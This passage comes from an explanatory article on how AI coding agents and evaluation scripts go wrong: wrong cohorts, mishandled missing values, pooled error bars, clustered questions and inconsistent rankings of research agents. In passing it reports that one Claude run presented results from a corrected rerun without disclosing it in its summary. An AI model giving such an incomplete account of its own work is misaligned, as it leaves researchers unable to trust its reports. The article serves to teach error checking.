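The same was true of the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly two groups reach an outcome. The reference value of 1.434 means that eyes whose vision was five letters better at the start reached the outcome at a 43% higher rate at any given time. Five runs with the smaller cohort gave 1.075 per letter, which over five letters is 1.075⁵, or about 1.436. Checking only the estimates would therefore not have revealed that Claude had selected the wrong patients.

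A finished plan with explicit boundaries largely solved the cohort problem. According to the study's text, every completed run with such a plan matched the reference cohort, although its table lists one with 5,809 eyes. But Claude made a different error. It included the number of injections in the formula for the hazard ratio, despite an instruction in the plan to leave it out and an explanation of why. In four of the eight completed runs the hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26, while in the other four it stayed near 1.43.

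The run with 5,809 eyes also had too many rows. The analysis divides each eye's follow-up into intervals, with one row per interval. Claude's code split the intervals too finely and produced 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the reference table. The extra rows made the statistical model look more accurate, raising its concordance (the share of pairs in which it correctly predicts which eye reaches the outcome first) from 0.749 to 0.867. The number of rows had grown by a factor of 2.3, again too little to trigger Khurana's monitor, but comparing it with the expected number would have revealed the error.

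In the same run, the result for another outcome, how long an eye kept good vision, was in the wrong direction. Claude's summary described better vision at the start as "paradoxically" associated with keeping good vision for a shorter time. A summary from a different run concluded that one drug was superior for an outcome on which the original study had found no difference. Only these two summaries had notable problems. Of the other 15, 8 were satisfactory on all three criteria and 7 had a minor issue in one. Claude had mostly copied the numbers from its logs correctly, so checking the text against the log would have missed the more serious errors.

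A good plan was also weak evidence of good code. Two of the best plans led to the worst implementations. One of these crashed, and its written results came from a corrected rerun that was not disclosed in the summary. The analysis with the least specific plan used the correct cohort.

When the researchers asked Claude about the published study without giving it any files, it gave the correct cohort size, 5,978 eyes, but the analyses still reported 5,794. A script that checked the cohort size against the expected number could have stopped when the two differed. Most new data have no published number to check against, but a researcher can often get an expected number from a simple independent count.

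The study used one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned, so the frequency of errors may differ elsewhere. Its reference analysis was also imperfect, because several variables violated an assumption of the statistical method. Claude's original runs did not test for this, but when the researchers asked for such tests, Claude did them in 17 of 18 runs.

### When the number of rows is right

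A table can have every expected row and still treat missing people as real observations. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) found such a case in Next Steps, a study that has followed people born in England in 1989–90 from the age of 14. They had eight language models prepare 102 variables in 20 tasks, with three attempts at each task. All eight were open-weight, so researchers can run them on their own computers without sending personal data to a company.

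The researchers compared each model's table cell by cell with one prepared by experienced survey researchers. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, produced 85.9% of the variables correctly. Ministral 3 14B, the weakest of the seven models that produced valid output, created 95.4% of the requested variables but only 52.6% correctly. Its scripts ran without warnings and its columns looked normal, so the errors appeared only in the comparison.

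One of these errors concerned income at age 32, for which the survey uses −1 for people to whom the question did not apply. Ministral wrote 1, which is a valid income category, so those people entered the analysis with an income. In a simple regression on the correct data, people who had been in paid work at 19 had incomes £38.64 lower than others at 32. In Ministral's data, their incomes were £10.60 higher, and the estimated difference between two ethnic groups rose from £54 to £165.

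In another mistake with missing values, Ministral filled gaps in the variable for sex in the wrong order, but the estimated difference in body mass index between men and women changed only from −0.68 to −0.66. The number of wrong cells is a poor guide to how much the results will change, because that depends on whose values are wrong and how the analysis uses them. Nixon and colleagues accepted a categorical variable as correct if 95% of its cells matched, so some wrong cells could go unflagged.

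Missing values accounted for many of the models' errors. When the researchers excluded them from the comparison, Ministral's share of correct variables rose from 55.1% to 80.5%. Most projects have no finished table to compare with, but a researcher can still count the missing values in each column before and after every step. Doing so for the income variable would have exposed the loss of a whole group of missing values.

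### Checking an analysis while it runs

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents RADAR, a system that applies such checks during the analysis. RADAR first searches the available files and records which parts it has inspected. The agent then submits each operation in a fixed format that names its input tables and its output. RADAR records the columns and number of rows in each table, and any values the agent has looked up.

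RADAR compares a database query with these records before running it. If the agent filters for the country "United States" but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", ordinary software would return an empty table. RADAR instead rejects the query and lists the column's actual values. It does this only if it has a complete list of those values, since a value missing from a short preview may still occur further down.

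RADAR also checks how tables are merged. In one task, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. An earlier system merged them without specifying which rows belonged together, and returned all 25 possible pairs. RADAR rejected the same kind of merge, and the agent then paired the entries by rank. If a query runs but returns no rows, RADAR examines the filter values and keys and sends the agent a diagnosis. The agent decides whether to change the query, because an empty result can be correct.

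Yan and colleagues tested RADAR on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks and compared it with DS-STAR, an agent that reviews its own plans and results. Both used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RADAR made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. It also left fewer tasks unanswered (24, compared with 84), so it did not reduce silent errors by refusing more tasks. RADAR still gave a silently wrong answer on 27% of the tasks.

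These counts include only answers that scored zero. Some tasks allow partial credit, so an answer with a smaller mistake might not be counted.

The checks could not detect most of the remaining errors. Errors in transforming data, such as faulty merges, fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%. Errors in choosing the data or its scope fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% and made up more than half of the remaining errors. RADAR can reject a filter for a country that does not occur in the data. But if the question concerns 2022 and the agent filters for 2021, the filter does not conflict with the data when both years are present. Detecting that mistake requires interpreting the question, which RADAR leaves to the language model.

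RADAR also skips a check when it doesn't support the structure of a query or lacks complete information about a column, so the initial search of the files matters a great deal. When Yan and colleagues removed that search and kept the checks, silent errors rose to 409, about the same as with DS-STAR. When they removed the checks and kept the search, silent errors rose to 377.

### Accounting for every row

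A researcher can apply the same idea to a short script by keeping a record of every change in the number of rows. Suppose the program in the invented evaluation crashed and restarted. The log now has 207 lines for 200 tasks. One line broke off in the crash, and the program ran that task again. It also wrote the records of six successful tasks twice. A careful script accounts for the lines as follows:

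| Step | Rows before | Change | Rows after | Different tasks | Successes | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | 207 | −1 | 206 | 200 | 126 | One incomplete line |
| Remove repeats | 206 | −6 | 200 | 200 | 120 | Six successes recorded twice |
| Add categories | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 120 | Six tasks without a category go under "none" |
| Score timeouts | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 120 | 20 blank scores become 0 |
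| Compute the average | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 120 | 120 / 200 = 60.0% |

A script that relies on the default settings handles the same log differently. Of the six tasks without a category, one was a success and five were failures:

| Step | Rows before | Change | Rows after | Different tasks | Successes | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | 207 | −1 | 206 | 200 | 126 | The script skips the incomplete line |
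| Add categories | 206 | −6 | 200 | 194 | 125 | The inner join drops six tasks |
| Compute the average | 200 | −20 | 180 | 174 | 125 | The average skips timeouts: 125 / 180 = 69.4% |

After the merge this table has exactly 200 rows, because the six repeated records make up for the six lost tasks. A check of the total alone would pass. The column for different tasks exposes the problem, and three lines placed just before the average can test for it automatically:

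```python
assert len(table) == 200
assert set(table["task_id"]) == set(planned["task_id"])
assert table["success"].notna().all()
```

The faulty table passes the first line but fails the second, which checks that the table contains exactly the 200 planned tasks. Even if someone repaired the merge and removed the repeated records, the third line would stop the script because 20 scores are blank. The researcher would then have to decide how to count the timeouts before the script could produce a percentage.

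## Thirty questions run ten times: which error bar is right

A table can pass all three of those tests and still end up with an error bar several times too short, because the length of the bar depends on which rows count as separate evidence. Another invented evaluation shows how large the difference can be. It has 30 questions, and a model answers each one in ten runs with ten different seeds. The model has a 90% chance of answering each of 15 easy questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of 15 hard ones. Suppose its answers turn out like this:

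| Easy questions | Correct in ten runs | Hard questions | Correct in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

The log has 300 rows, and 150 of the answers are correct, so the average is 50%. The ten runs have 13, 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 15, 16, 17 and 18 correct answers out of 30. Accuracy ranges from 43.3% to 60.0%, so quoting only the best run would add ten percentage points to the result.

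### Three standard errors from one log

The usual formula for the standard error of an average is

SE = s / √n, where s² = Σ(x − x̄)² / (n − 1)

In the formula, n is the number of values, x̄ is their average and s is their standard deviation, which measures how far the values typically lie from the average. A script can apply the formula to the ten run scores, the 300 single answers or the 30 question averages. All three sets average 50%. The last column gives the usual 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average.

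| Values | n | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run scores | 10 | 5.4 points | 1.7 points | 46.6% to 53.4% |
| Single answers | 300 | 50.1 points | 2.9 points | 44.3% to 55.7% |
| Question averages | 30 | 41.7 points | 7.6 points | 35.1% to 64.9% |

For answers that are either right or wrong, the formula simplifies to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers. Many scripts use this version, which gives √(0.5 × 0.5/300), or 2.9 points, here.

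The 1.7-point error bar measures how much the average would vary if the model answered the same 30 questions in ten new runs. The 7.6-point error bar measures how much it would vary if the researcher also replaced the questions with 30 others of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy and accuracy across all questions of that kind generalized accuracy. The smaller error bar is right for checking whether an update changed a model's score on a fixed test, and the larger one is right for claims about how well a model handles a type of question. The choice can change a conclusion, because two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

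The 2.9 points answer neither question. To see why, split the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a single answer into two parts. Chance within a question contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The difference between easy and hard questions contributes 0.4² = 0.16, because each type lies 0.4 from the average. The standard errors then follow from what each part is divided by:

- Same questions, new runs: √(0.09/300) = 1.7 points
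- New questions, new runs: √(0.16/30 + 0.09/300) = 7.5 points
- 300 answers treated as independent: √(0.16/300 + 0.09/300) = 2.9 points

The last line divides the variance between questions by 300, although the log contains only 30 questions. It would be correct for 300 different questions answered once each. (The 7.5 uses the model's true success rates, while the 7.6 comes from this particular log and the division by n − 1.)

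If the researcher repeated the whole evaluation many times with new questions, only about 55% of the intervals based on 2.9 points would contain the true average, and about 35% of those based on 1.7 points would.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling all the answers in this way and recommends computing the standard error from the question averages. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, make this mistake when they recommend a formula that divides by the number of questions times the number of runs, which gives 2.9 points for this log. Later in the paper they warn against pooling and split the variance correctly, which gives 7.5 points. A coding agent that took its formula from the earlier passage could cite the paper in support of the wrong error bar.

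### More runs or more questions

A single run of the 30 questions would have a standard error of √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. Ten runs reduce it to 7.5 points, but no number of runs could bring it below √(0.16/30), or 7.3 points, because every run uses the same questions. Asking 300 different questions once each would take the same number of answers and reduce the standard error to 2.9 points.

Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 answers among benchmark questions when differences between questions contribute five times as much variance as chance. Asking 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than asking 10 questions 40 times each. Money is better spent on repeating questions only when the benchmark has no unused questions left.

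Researchers sometimes try to remove the variation between runs by setting the model's temperature to zero, since temperature controls how randomly it picks its words. Miller advises against this unless the researcher wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose the invented questions each have two possible answers. At temperature zero, a model that always picked its likelier answer would get every easy question right and every hard one wrong. The error bar based on runs would shrink to zero, while the one based on questions would grow from 7.6 to 9.3 points.

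In practice, runs at temperature zero still differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software. They ran every combination of three open-weight models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The largest standard deviation between runs, 1.8 points, occurred at temperature zero. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) were identical, and then the phrasing differed slightly. This led to different searches of the code, and only one of the runs solved the task.

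Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a researcher needs about 9 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. These numbers account for variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks. One of their agents solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs, so the standard error over ten runs is 1.0/√10, or 0.3 points. Splitting the variance as above gives a standard error of about 1.8 points for a new set of 500 similar tasks, six times as large. Ten runs can therefore measure an agent's score on this benchmark precisely while leaving its score on other tasks much less certain.

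### When questions share a passage

Now suppose the 30 questions come from six reading passages, with five questions about each, and questions about the same passage are similarly difficult. The model is right 90% of the time on each of three passages and 10% of the time on each of the other three. The log and the 50% average are the same as before, but the researcher now has six independent passages instead of 30 independent questions. Each passage is a cluster, a group of items whose results tend to be similar.

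Miller gives this formula for the clustered standard error:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error calculated from the question averages, here 7.6 points, and n is the number of questions. s_ic is the average score on question i in passage c, and s̄ is the overall average. The triple sum takes every pair of different questions about the same passage, multiplies their differences from the overall average, and adds up the products. The product is about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for two easy questions and about (−0.4) × (−0.4) = 0.16 for two hard ones. These positive products raise the standard error from 7.6 to about 16 points. If each passage mixed easy and hard questions, many products would be negative, and the sum would add little or nothing.

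A shorter calculation gives nearly the same result. For each of the six passages, the five question scores' deviations from the overall average add up to +2 or −2, so the clustered standard error is √(6 × 2²)/30, or 16.3 points.

In Miller's results from Anthropic models, the clustered standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, was 1.34 points, 3.05 times the 0.44 from the ordinary formula. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Shared passages therefore don't always increase the standard error much, and a researcher has to calculate the clustered error to find out whether they do.

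Alignment experiments often have few prompts and many answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) includes one measurement with 5,200 scored answers to only 8 distinct prompts. If all the answers to a prompt scored the same, treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of √650, or about 25. The study avoids this by averaging within each prompt first. It argues for fixing this rule in advance because pooling the answers leaves the average unchanged and only narrows the interval, which readers can easily miss.

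### Why six clusters are too few

Miller's clustered formula has to estimate how much passages differ in difficulty, and six passages provide little evidence about that. Suppose half of all such passages are easy and half are hard, so the model's true average is 50%. Six passages drawn at random can form 64 equally likely sequences of easy and hard. Ignoring the small effect of chance in the answers, the 95% interval includes 50% only when the draw contains two, three or four easy passages, which happens in 50 of the 64 sequences, or 78%. In the two worst cases, all six passages are easy or all six are hard, so the researcher finds an average near 90% or 10% with a standard error close to zero.

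A standard correction for small samples treats the six passage averages as six values. It divides by n − 1 instead of n, which raises the standard error from 16.3 to 17.9 points. It also replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.57, from Student's t distribution for six values. With both changes, the interval covers the truth in 62 of 64 cases. But for the invented log it runs from 4% to 96%, so the researcher has learned almost nothing about other passages.

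*GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb, which it credits to Cameron and Miller (a different Miller), that clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of using few templates on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing the details. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of problems. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was nearly the same width in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

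Qiu also tried a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole clusters from the sample and records how much the average changes. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, they did so 82% of the time for 40 tasks from four projects, 53% for two projects and 0% for one. With one project, every redraw gives the same data, so the estimated variation is zero.

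The remedy that Qiu tested takes the missing information from other results. It multiplies the ordinary standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of questions per cluster and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. For GSM-Symbolic, ρ was 0.74, so with ten problems per template the multiplier is 2.8. In the passage example ρ is about 0.95 and m is 5, and the multiplier of 2.2 turns 7.6 points into about 17, close to the result of Miller's formula. With ρ estimated from other problems or from earlier systems, the wider intervals had a coverage of 93% to 98% on the samples with few clusters. But ρ varies from one model to another, and the correction worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage there was only 76% with ten templates.

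If no earlier results exist, a researcher can report the clusters separately. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), a study of simulated mental-health patients, does this for comparisons that involve only four language models, on the grounds that four clusters are too few for a trustworthy interval. In the invented case, a reader would learn more from the six passage averages (90%, 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% and 10%) than from the overall average of 50% with any error bar.

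### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose a second model answers the same 30 questions in ten runs and averages 58%, also with a standard error of 7.6 points. A script that treats the two results as independent would combine the errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 10.7 points, giving the 8-point lead a 95% interval from −13 to +29 points.

This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Easy questions raise both scores and hard ones lower both, so much of the variation disappears when the researcher subtracts one score from the other on each question. Miller therefore recommends computing the standard error from these differences:

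SE_paired = √( Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

d_i is the second model's average on question i minus the first model's, and d̄ is the average of these differences. Suppose the 30 differences are as follows:

| Second model minus first | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| +30 points | 3 |
| +20 points | 7 |
| +10 points | 8 |
| 0 | 6 |
| −10 points | 5 |
| −20 points | 1 |

Their average is +8 points and their standard deviation is 13.5 points. Dividing by √30 gives a standard error of 2.5 points, so the interval runs from about +3 to +13. This paired calculation supports the claim that the second model is better at questions of this kind, which the unpaired calculation did not.

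The gain depends on how closely the two models agree about which questions are hard. The same standard error follows from

SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the models' question averages. In the example r is 0.95. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks. With r at 0.5, the paired standard error would be 7.6 points, and a lead of 8 points would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

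When the questions share passages, the differences may do so too. For instance, the second model might gain most of its lead on a single passage. Miller's formula for this case sums over all pairs of questions in each passage, including each question with itself:

SE_paired,clustered = (1/n) × √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) )

It needs many clusters for the same reason as the formula for one model.

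### Small benchmarks and the normal curve

The multiplier of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies using it, because the average of many independent values approximately follows that curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that current benchmarks often have too few questions for this approximation, since tests of specialized or difficult work are expensive to write and may contain only tens or hundreds of questions.

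The failure is easiest to see when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all of 20 different questions correctly, √(p(1 − p)/n) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 questions are too few to remove all doubt. If the model misses one, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested how often such intervals are wrong by simulating evaluations whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each accuracy, they generated datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with 200 of each size, or 80,000 datasets in total. With 100 independent questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

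For a single model and independent questions, they recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval, from 1927, has this center and half-width:

center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The other option is a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about the accuracy and updates it with the data. If every accuracy is equally likely at first, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + number correct, 1 + number wrong), whose middle 95% also begins at 84% in this example. Both take one or two lines of Python with the SciPy library:

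```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta
binomtest(k=20, n=20).proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")
beta(1 + 20, 1 + 0).interval(0.95)
```

In simulations with questions clustered by task, both the ordinary and the clustered normal formula gave intervals that were too narrow on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that allowed each cluster its own success rate reached the intended coverage at every dataset size. Such a model could also suit the 30 questions run ten times, with each question as a cluster of ten answers. For comparing two models on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian model, one that accounts for the pairing, and they provide code for both Bayesian models.

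The main simulations favor the Bayesian methods because they draw the true accuracies from the same distribution that those methods assume. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the tests with models that were mostly good or mostly bad, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones. Their disagreement with Miller is narrower than the paper's title implies. Miller recommends the normal formula for large numbers of questions and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000, a size at which Bowyer and colleagues expect the methods to agree.

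For the invented log, choosing the right n matters far more than choosing the right formula. The normal formula's coverage fell 2.5 percentage points short with 100 independent questions, but it falls about 40 points short when the 300 answers are pooled. Wilson's formula does not fix this, because for 150 correct answers out of 300 it gives an interval from 44.4% to 55.6%, almost the same as the normal formula with n = 300.

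### What the bar on a plot stands for

A plotting script could draw any of the following around the 50% average, and all of them would look alike:

| Bar shows | Length on each side | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of questions | 41.7 points | How much the model's success differs between questions |
| Standard deviation of runs | 5.4 points | How much one run's score differs from another's |
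| Standard error from questions | 7.6 points | How precisely the evaluation measures the average |
| 95% interval from questions | 14.9 points | A range that should contain the true average 95% of the time |

A standard deviation measures the spread of the values, so it stays about the same when a researcher adds more questions. The standard error and the confidence interval shrink. With four times as many questions of the same kind, the standard deviation of 41.7 points would hardly change, but the standard error would fall from 7.6 to about 3.8.

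Error bars on charts of AI results often extend one standard error to each side. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that such a bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, although many readers think it is nearly certain to. A 95% interval is about twice as long. Arawjo also found charts from AI companies that didn't clearly identify their error bars. One caption from Anthropic mentioned only bootstrap sampling "within problems". If that means redrawing the answers to each problem while keeping the problems fixed, the bars correspond to the 1.7 points in the invented case and leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

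Checking whether two error bars overlap is a poor way to compare models, even when the bars are labeled correctly. Suppose the results are independent and the bars are equally long. If two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the bars show one standard error instead, the p-value is about 0.16. In the paired example, the two models' 95% intervals overlap for most of their length, yet the interval for their difference excludes zero. A chart that compares models on the same questions should therefore show the difference with its own error bar.

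### How often the mistake occurs, and how to spot it in code

People make this mistake too. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) corrects Gurov's earlier analysis of how long lines of code survive in 120 software projects. Lines enter and leave a project together, but the earlier analysis treated them as independent. Nine of fifteen effects were significant only under that assumption. In pilot data for *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), three language models reviewed the same code changes. Pooling their results gave a p-value of 0.044 for the effect of code quality. Clustering by code change raised it to 0.19, and clustering by software project to 0.25.

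Language models also write code that runs but uses an unsuitable statistical method. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 425 tasks, each with a scientific question and a dataset but no instructions about the method. The tasks contain traps such as outliers and clustered observations. On the 222 hard tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached the correct verdict on statistical significance in 58.3% of attempts, and in only 30.5% did it also get a p-value close to the reference. These figures cover every kind of mistake, so they don't show how often the model ignored clusters. In one task, GPT-5.4 identified the outliers but still used a method whose results they distorted.

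In a short script, the choice of error bar often comes down to a single column name. In pandas, `sem()` computes s/√n:

```python
log["score"].sem()                             # n = 300:  2.9 points
log.groupby("seed")["score"].mean().sem()      # n = 10:   1.7 points
log.groupby("item_id")["score"].mean().sem()   # n = 30:   7.6 points
log.groupby("passage")["score"].mean().sem()   # n = 6:   17.9 points
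```

The last line assumes that every passage has the same number of questions, since otherwise it would also change how much each question counts. Other signs are easy to miss:

| In the code | What to check |
|---|---|
| `n = len(log)` | Whether n counts answers instead of questions or passages |
| `.std()` without division by √n | Whether the label says "standard deviation" |
| `np.std(x)` | NumPy divides by n by default, which makes the result 9% too small for six values |
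| `ttest_ind(a, b)` | Whether both models answered the same questions, which calls for `ttest_rel` on question averages in the same order |
| `sns.barplot(data=log, ...)` | By default, the seaborn library redraws single rows to get a 95% interval, so the log needs averaging by question first |

A researcher can also test the script without reading it, by copying all 300 rows, giving the copies new seed numbers and running the script on the 600 rows. The copies add no information about the model. An error bar based on question averages stays at 7.6 points, but one based on single answers falls from 2.9 to 2.0, and one based on runs falls from 1.7 to 1.2.

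To test for clusters, the researcher copies the questions instead, giving each copy a new question number but keeping it in the same passage. The error bar based on question averages falls from 7.6 to 5.3 points, because the script counts 60 questions when there are only 30. Miller's clustered formula still gives about 16 points.

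## A results table that ranks the same agents in two orders

A script has to choose how to combine results into one number, and two reasonable choices can rank the same agents differently. This happens in a table in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave nine AI agents 15 scientific papers, most with an author from a US national laboratory, and asked each agent to carry out and write up a follow-up study proposed by one of the original authors.

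GPT-6 Astra graded the resulting 135 papers four times against a list of integrity criteria, such as whether the paper describes the method that the code used. A paper passed a criterion if it passed in at least three of the four gradings, and a clean paper is one that passed every criterion. The table gives the results, with running times from *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which re-analyzed the released data.

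| Agent | Average share of criteria passed | Papers passing at least 90% | Clean papers | Median hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 9 | 4 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 9 | 6 | 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.6% | 0 | 0 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
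| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 | 13.9 |

Opus 5.5 ranks second by average share and Sol ranks second by clean papers, but the two tie under the 90% rule. All nine agents score zero on the benchmark's main measure, which also requires a complete paper that meets the scientist's standard.

### How one set of judgments gives two orders

The judge's 2,376 verdicts come to about 18 criteria per paper. Opus 5.5 failed 9.6% of its criteria on average, with failures in 11 papers. Sol failed 11.3%, but in only 9 papers. Opus 5.5 therefore failed about 2.3 criteria per paper in which it had any failure, and Sol about 3.3.

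Going from ten failures to nine improves a score under the average share as much as going from one to none, while under the clean-paper rule only removing the last failure counts. The clean-paper rule suits a reader who wants to rely on a paper without checking it, and the average share suits someone who wants to know how much work is left to correct it. Both rules give a made-up result the same weight as a minor mismatch.

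The number of clean papers also depends on the number of criteria. If an agent passes each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, 60% of its papers will be clean with 10 criteria but only 36% with 20. In practice, failures cluster in the same papers. Opus 5.5 had 4 clean papers and Sol had 6, but if their failures had been spread at random, they would have had about 2.5 and 1.8.

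The same reversal occurs when Lee and colleagues compare two judges. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded 52 papers four times. Opus 5.5 was more consistent on single integrity criteria, giving the same rating all four times on 92.7% of them, compared with 87.6% for Astra. But it was less consistent about whether a paper was clean, giving the same verdict all four times on 69.2% of papers, compared with 86.5% for Astra. The two orders can differ because a changed rating on one criterion reverses the verdict only when the paper passes all the others.

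### Why 15 papers settle neither lead

Both agents worked on the same 15 problems, so only the problems where one succeeded and the other failed count in comparing their clean papers. In the best case for Sol, it produced clean papers on all four problems where Opus 5.5 did, and on two more. The p-value is then 0.5, because two coin tosses come out the same half the time. Any other overlap makes it higher, up to 0.75. To get below 0.05 with no losses, Sol would have needed six problems where only it succeeded. Even Astra's lead over Sol, 11 clean papers to 6, has a p-value of 0.06 in the best case.

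Opus 5.5's lead in average share is 1.65 points, or between four and five criteria out of roughly 260. The lead would disappear if Opus 5.5 had scored 25 points lower on one paper. A 95% interval around the lead would exclude zero only if the paper-by-paper differences between the two agents had a standard deviation below about 3 points. That is hardly possible when one criterion is worth almost 6 points and Sol was clean on at least two problems where Opus 5.5 was not.

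The choice of judge is another reason for doubt. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it rated 12 of them clean, while the original judge had rated only 6 of the same papers clean.

### Longer runs with lower scores

Pooling can also create a relationship that does not exist for any single agent. Across all 135 papers, longer runs tended to have lower integrity scores. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values and ranges from −1 to 1, was −0.37. The median run took 2.3 hours for clean papers and 9.2 hours for the rest. A reader might conclude that agents should stop sooner.

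The overall correlation may instead arise because faster agents tended to score higher. In the table, Astra was both the fastest agent and the best, while the two slowest had low scores. Across the nine rows, the rank correlation between median hours and average share is −0.73. Pooling all the runs carries this difference between agents into the overall correlation, even if run length doesn't affect any agent's score. Suppose one agent takes 1, 2 and 3 hours on three papers and scores 95% each time, while another takes 10, 15 and 20 hours and scores 60% each time. Neither does worse on longer runs, but the six runs together have a rank correlation of −0.88 between hours and score.

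Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this with an equation like the one in the voting study, with agents and research problems in place of counties and elections:

score = β × log(hours) + agent effect + task effect + error

Without the agent and task effects, β is −5.21, so (with natural logarithms) a run twice as long scores 3.6 points lower. Adding only the agent effect brings β to −0.33. With both effects, β is −0.61, so a run twice as long scores 0.4 points lower, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 points lower to 1.1 points higher. Run length could therefore still have a small effect.

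Lee and colleagues reached the same result by comparing pairs of runs. They used Somers' D, which is roughly the share of pairs in which the longer run scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower. When different agents worked on the same problem, D was −0.313, so longer runs tended to score lower. This association disappeared when they compared runs by the same agent on different problems, where D was −0.023, with an interval from −0.201 to 0.181.

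Their discussion of these results also mistakenly describes Sol as the only agent with papers that passed the integrity check, although the main table lists three. A chart in the same part of the paper covers 105 papers, which would be seven agents, so the passage probably dates from an earlier version of the study.

A researcher can check for this kind of pooling by subtracting each agent's own average before computing the correlation:

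```python
cols = ["log_hours", "score"]
within = runs[cols] - runs.groupby("agent")[cols].transform("mean")
within.corr()
```

### Weighting by item or by group

Averaging two group averages was an error in the first invented evaluation, but often both weightings are defensible. Suppose a benchmark has 900 easy items and 100 hard ones:

| Model | Easy items | Hard items | Item-weighted | Group-weighted |
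|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% (810 correct) | 30% (30 correct) | 840 / 1,000 = 84.0% | (90 + 30) / 2 = 60.0% |
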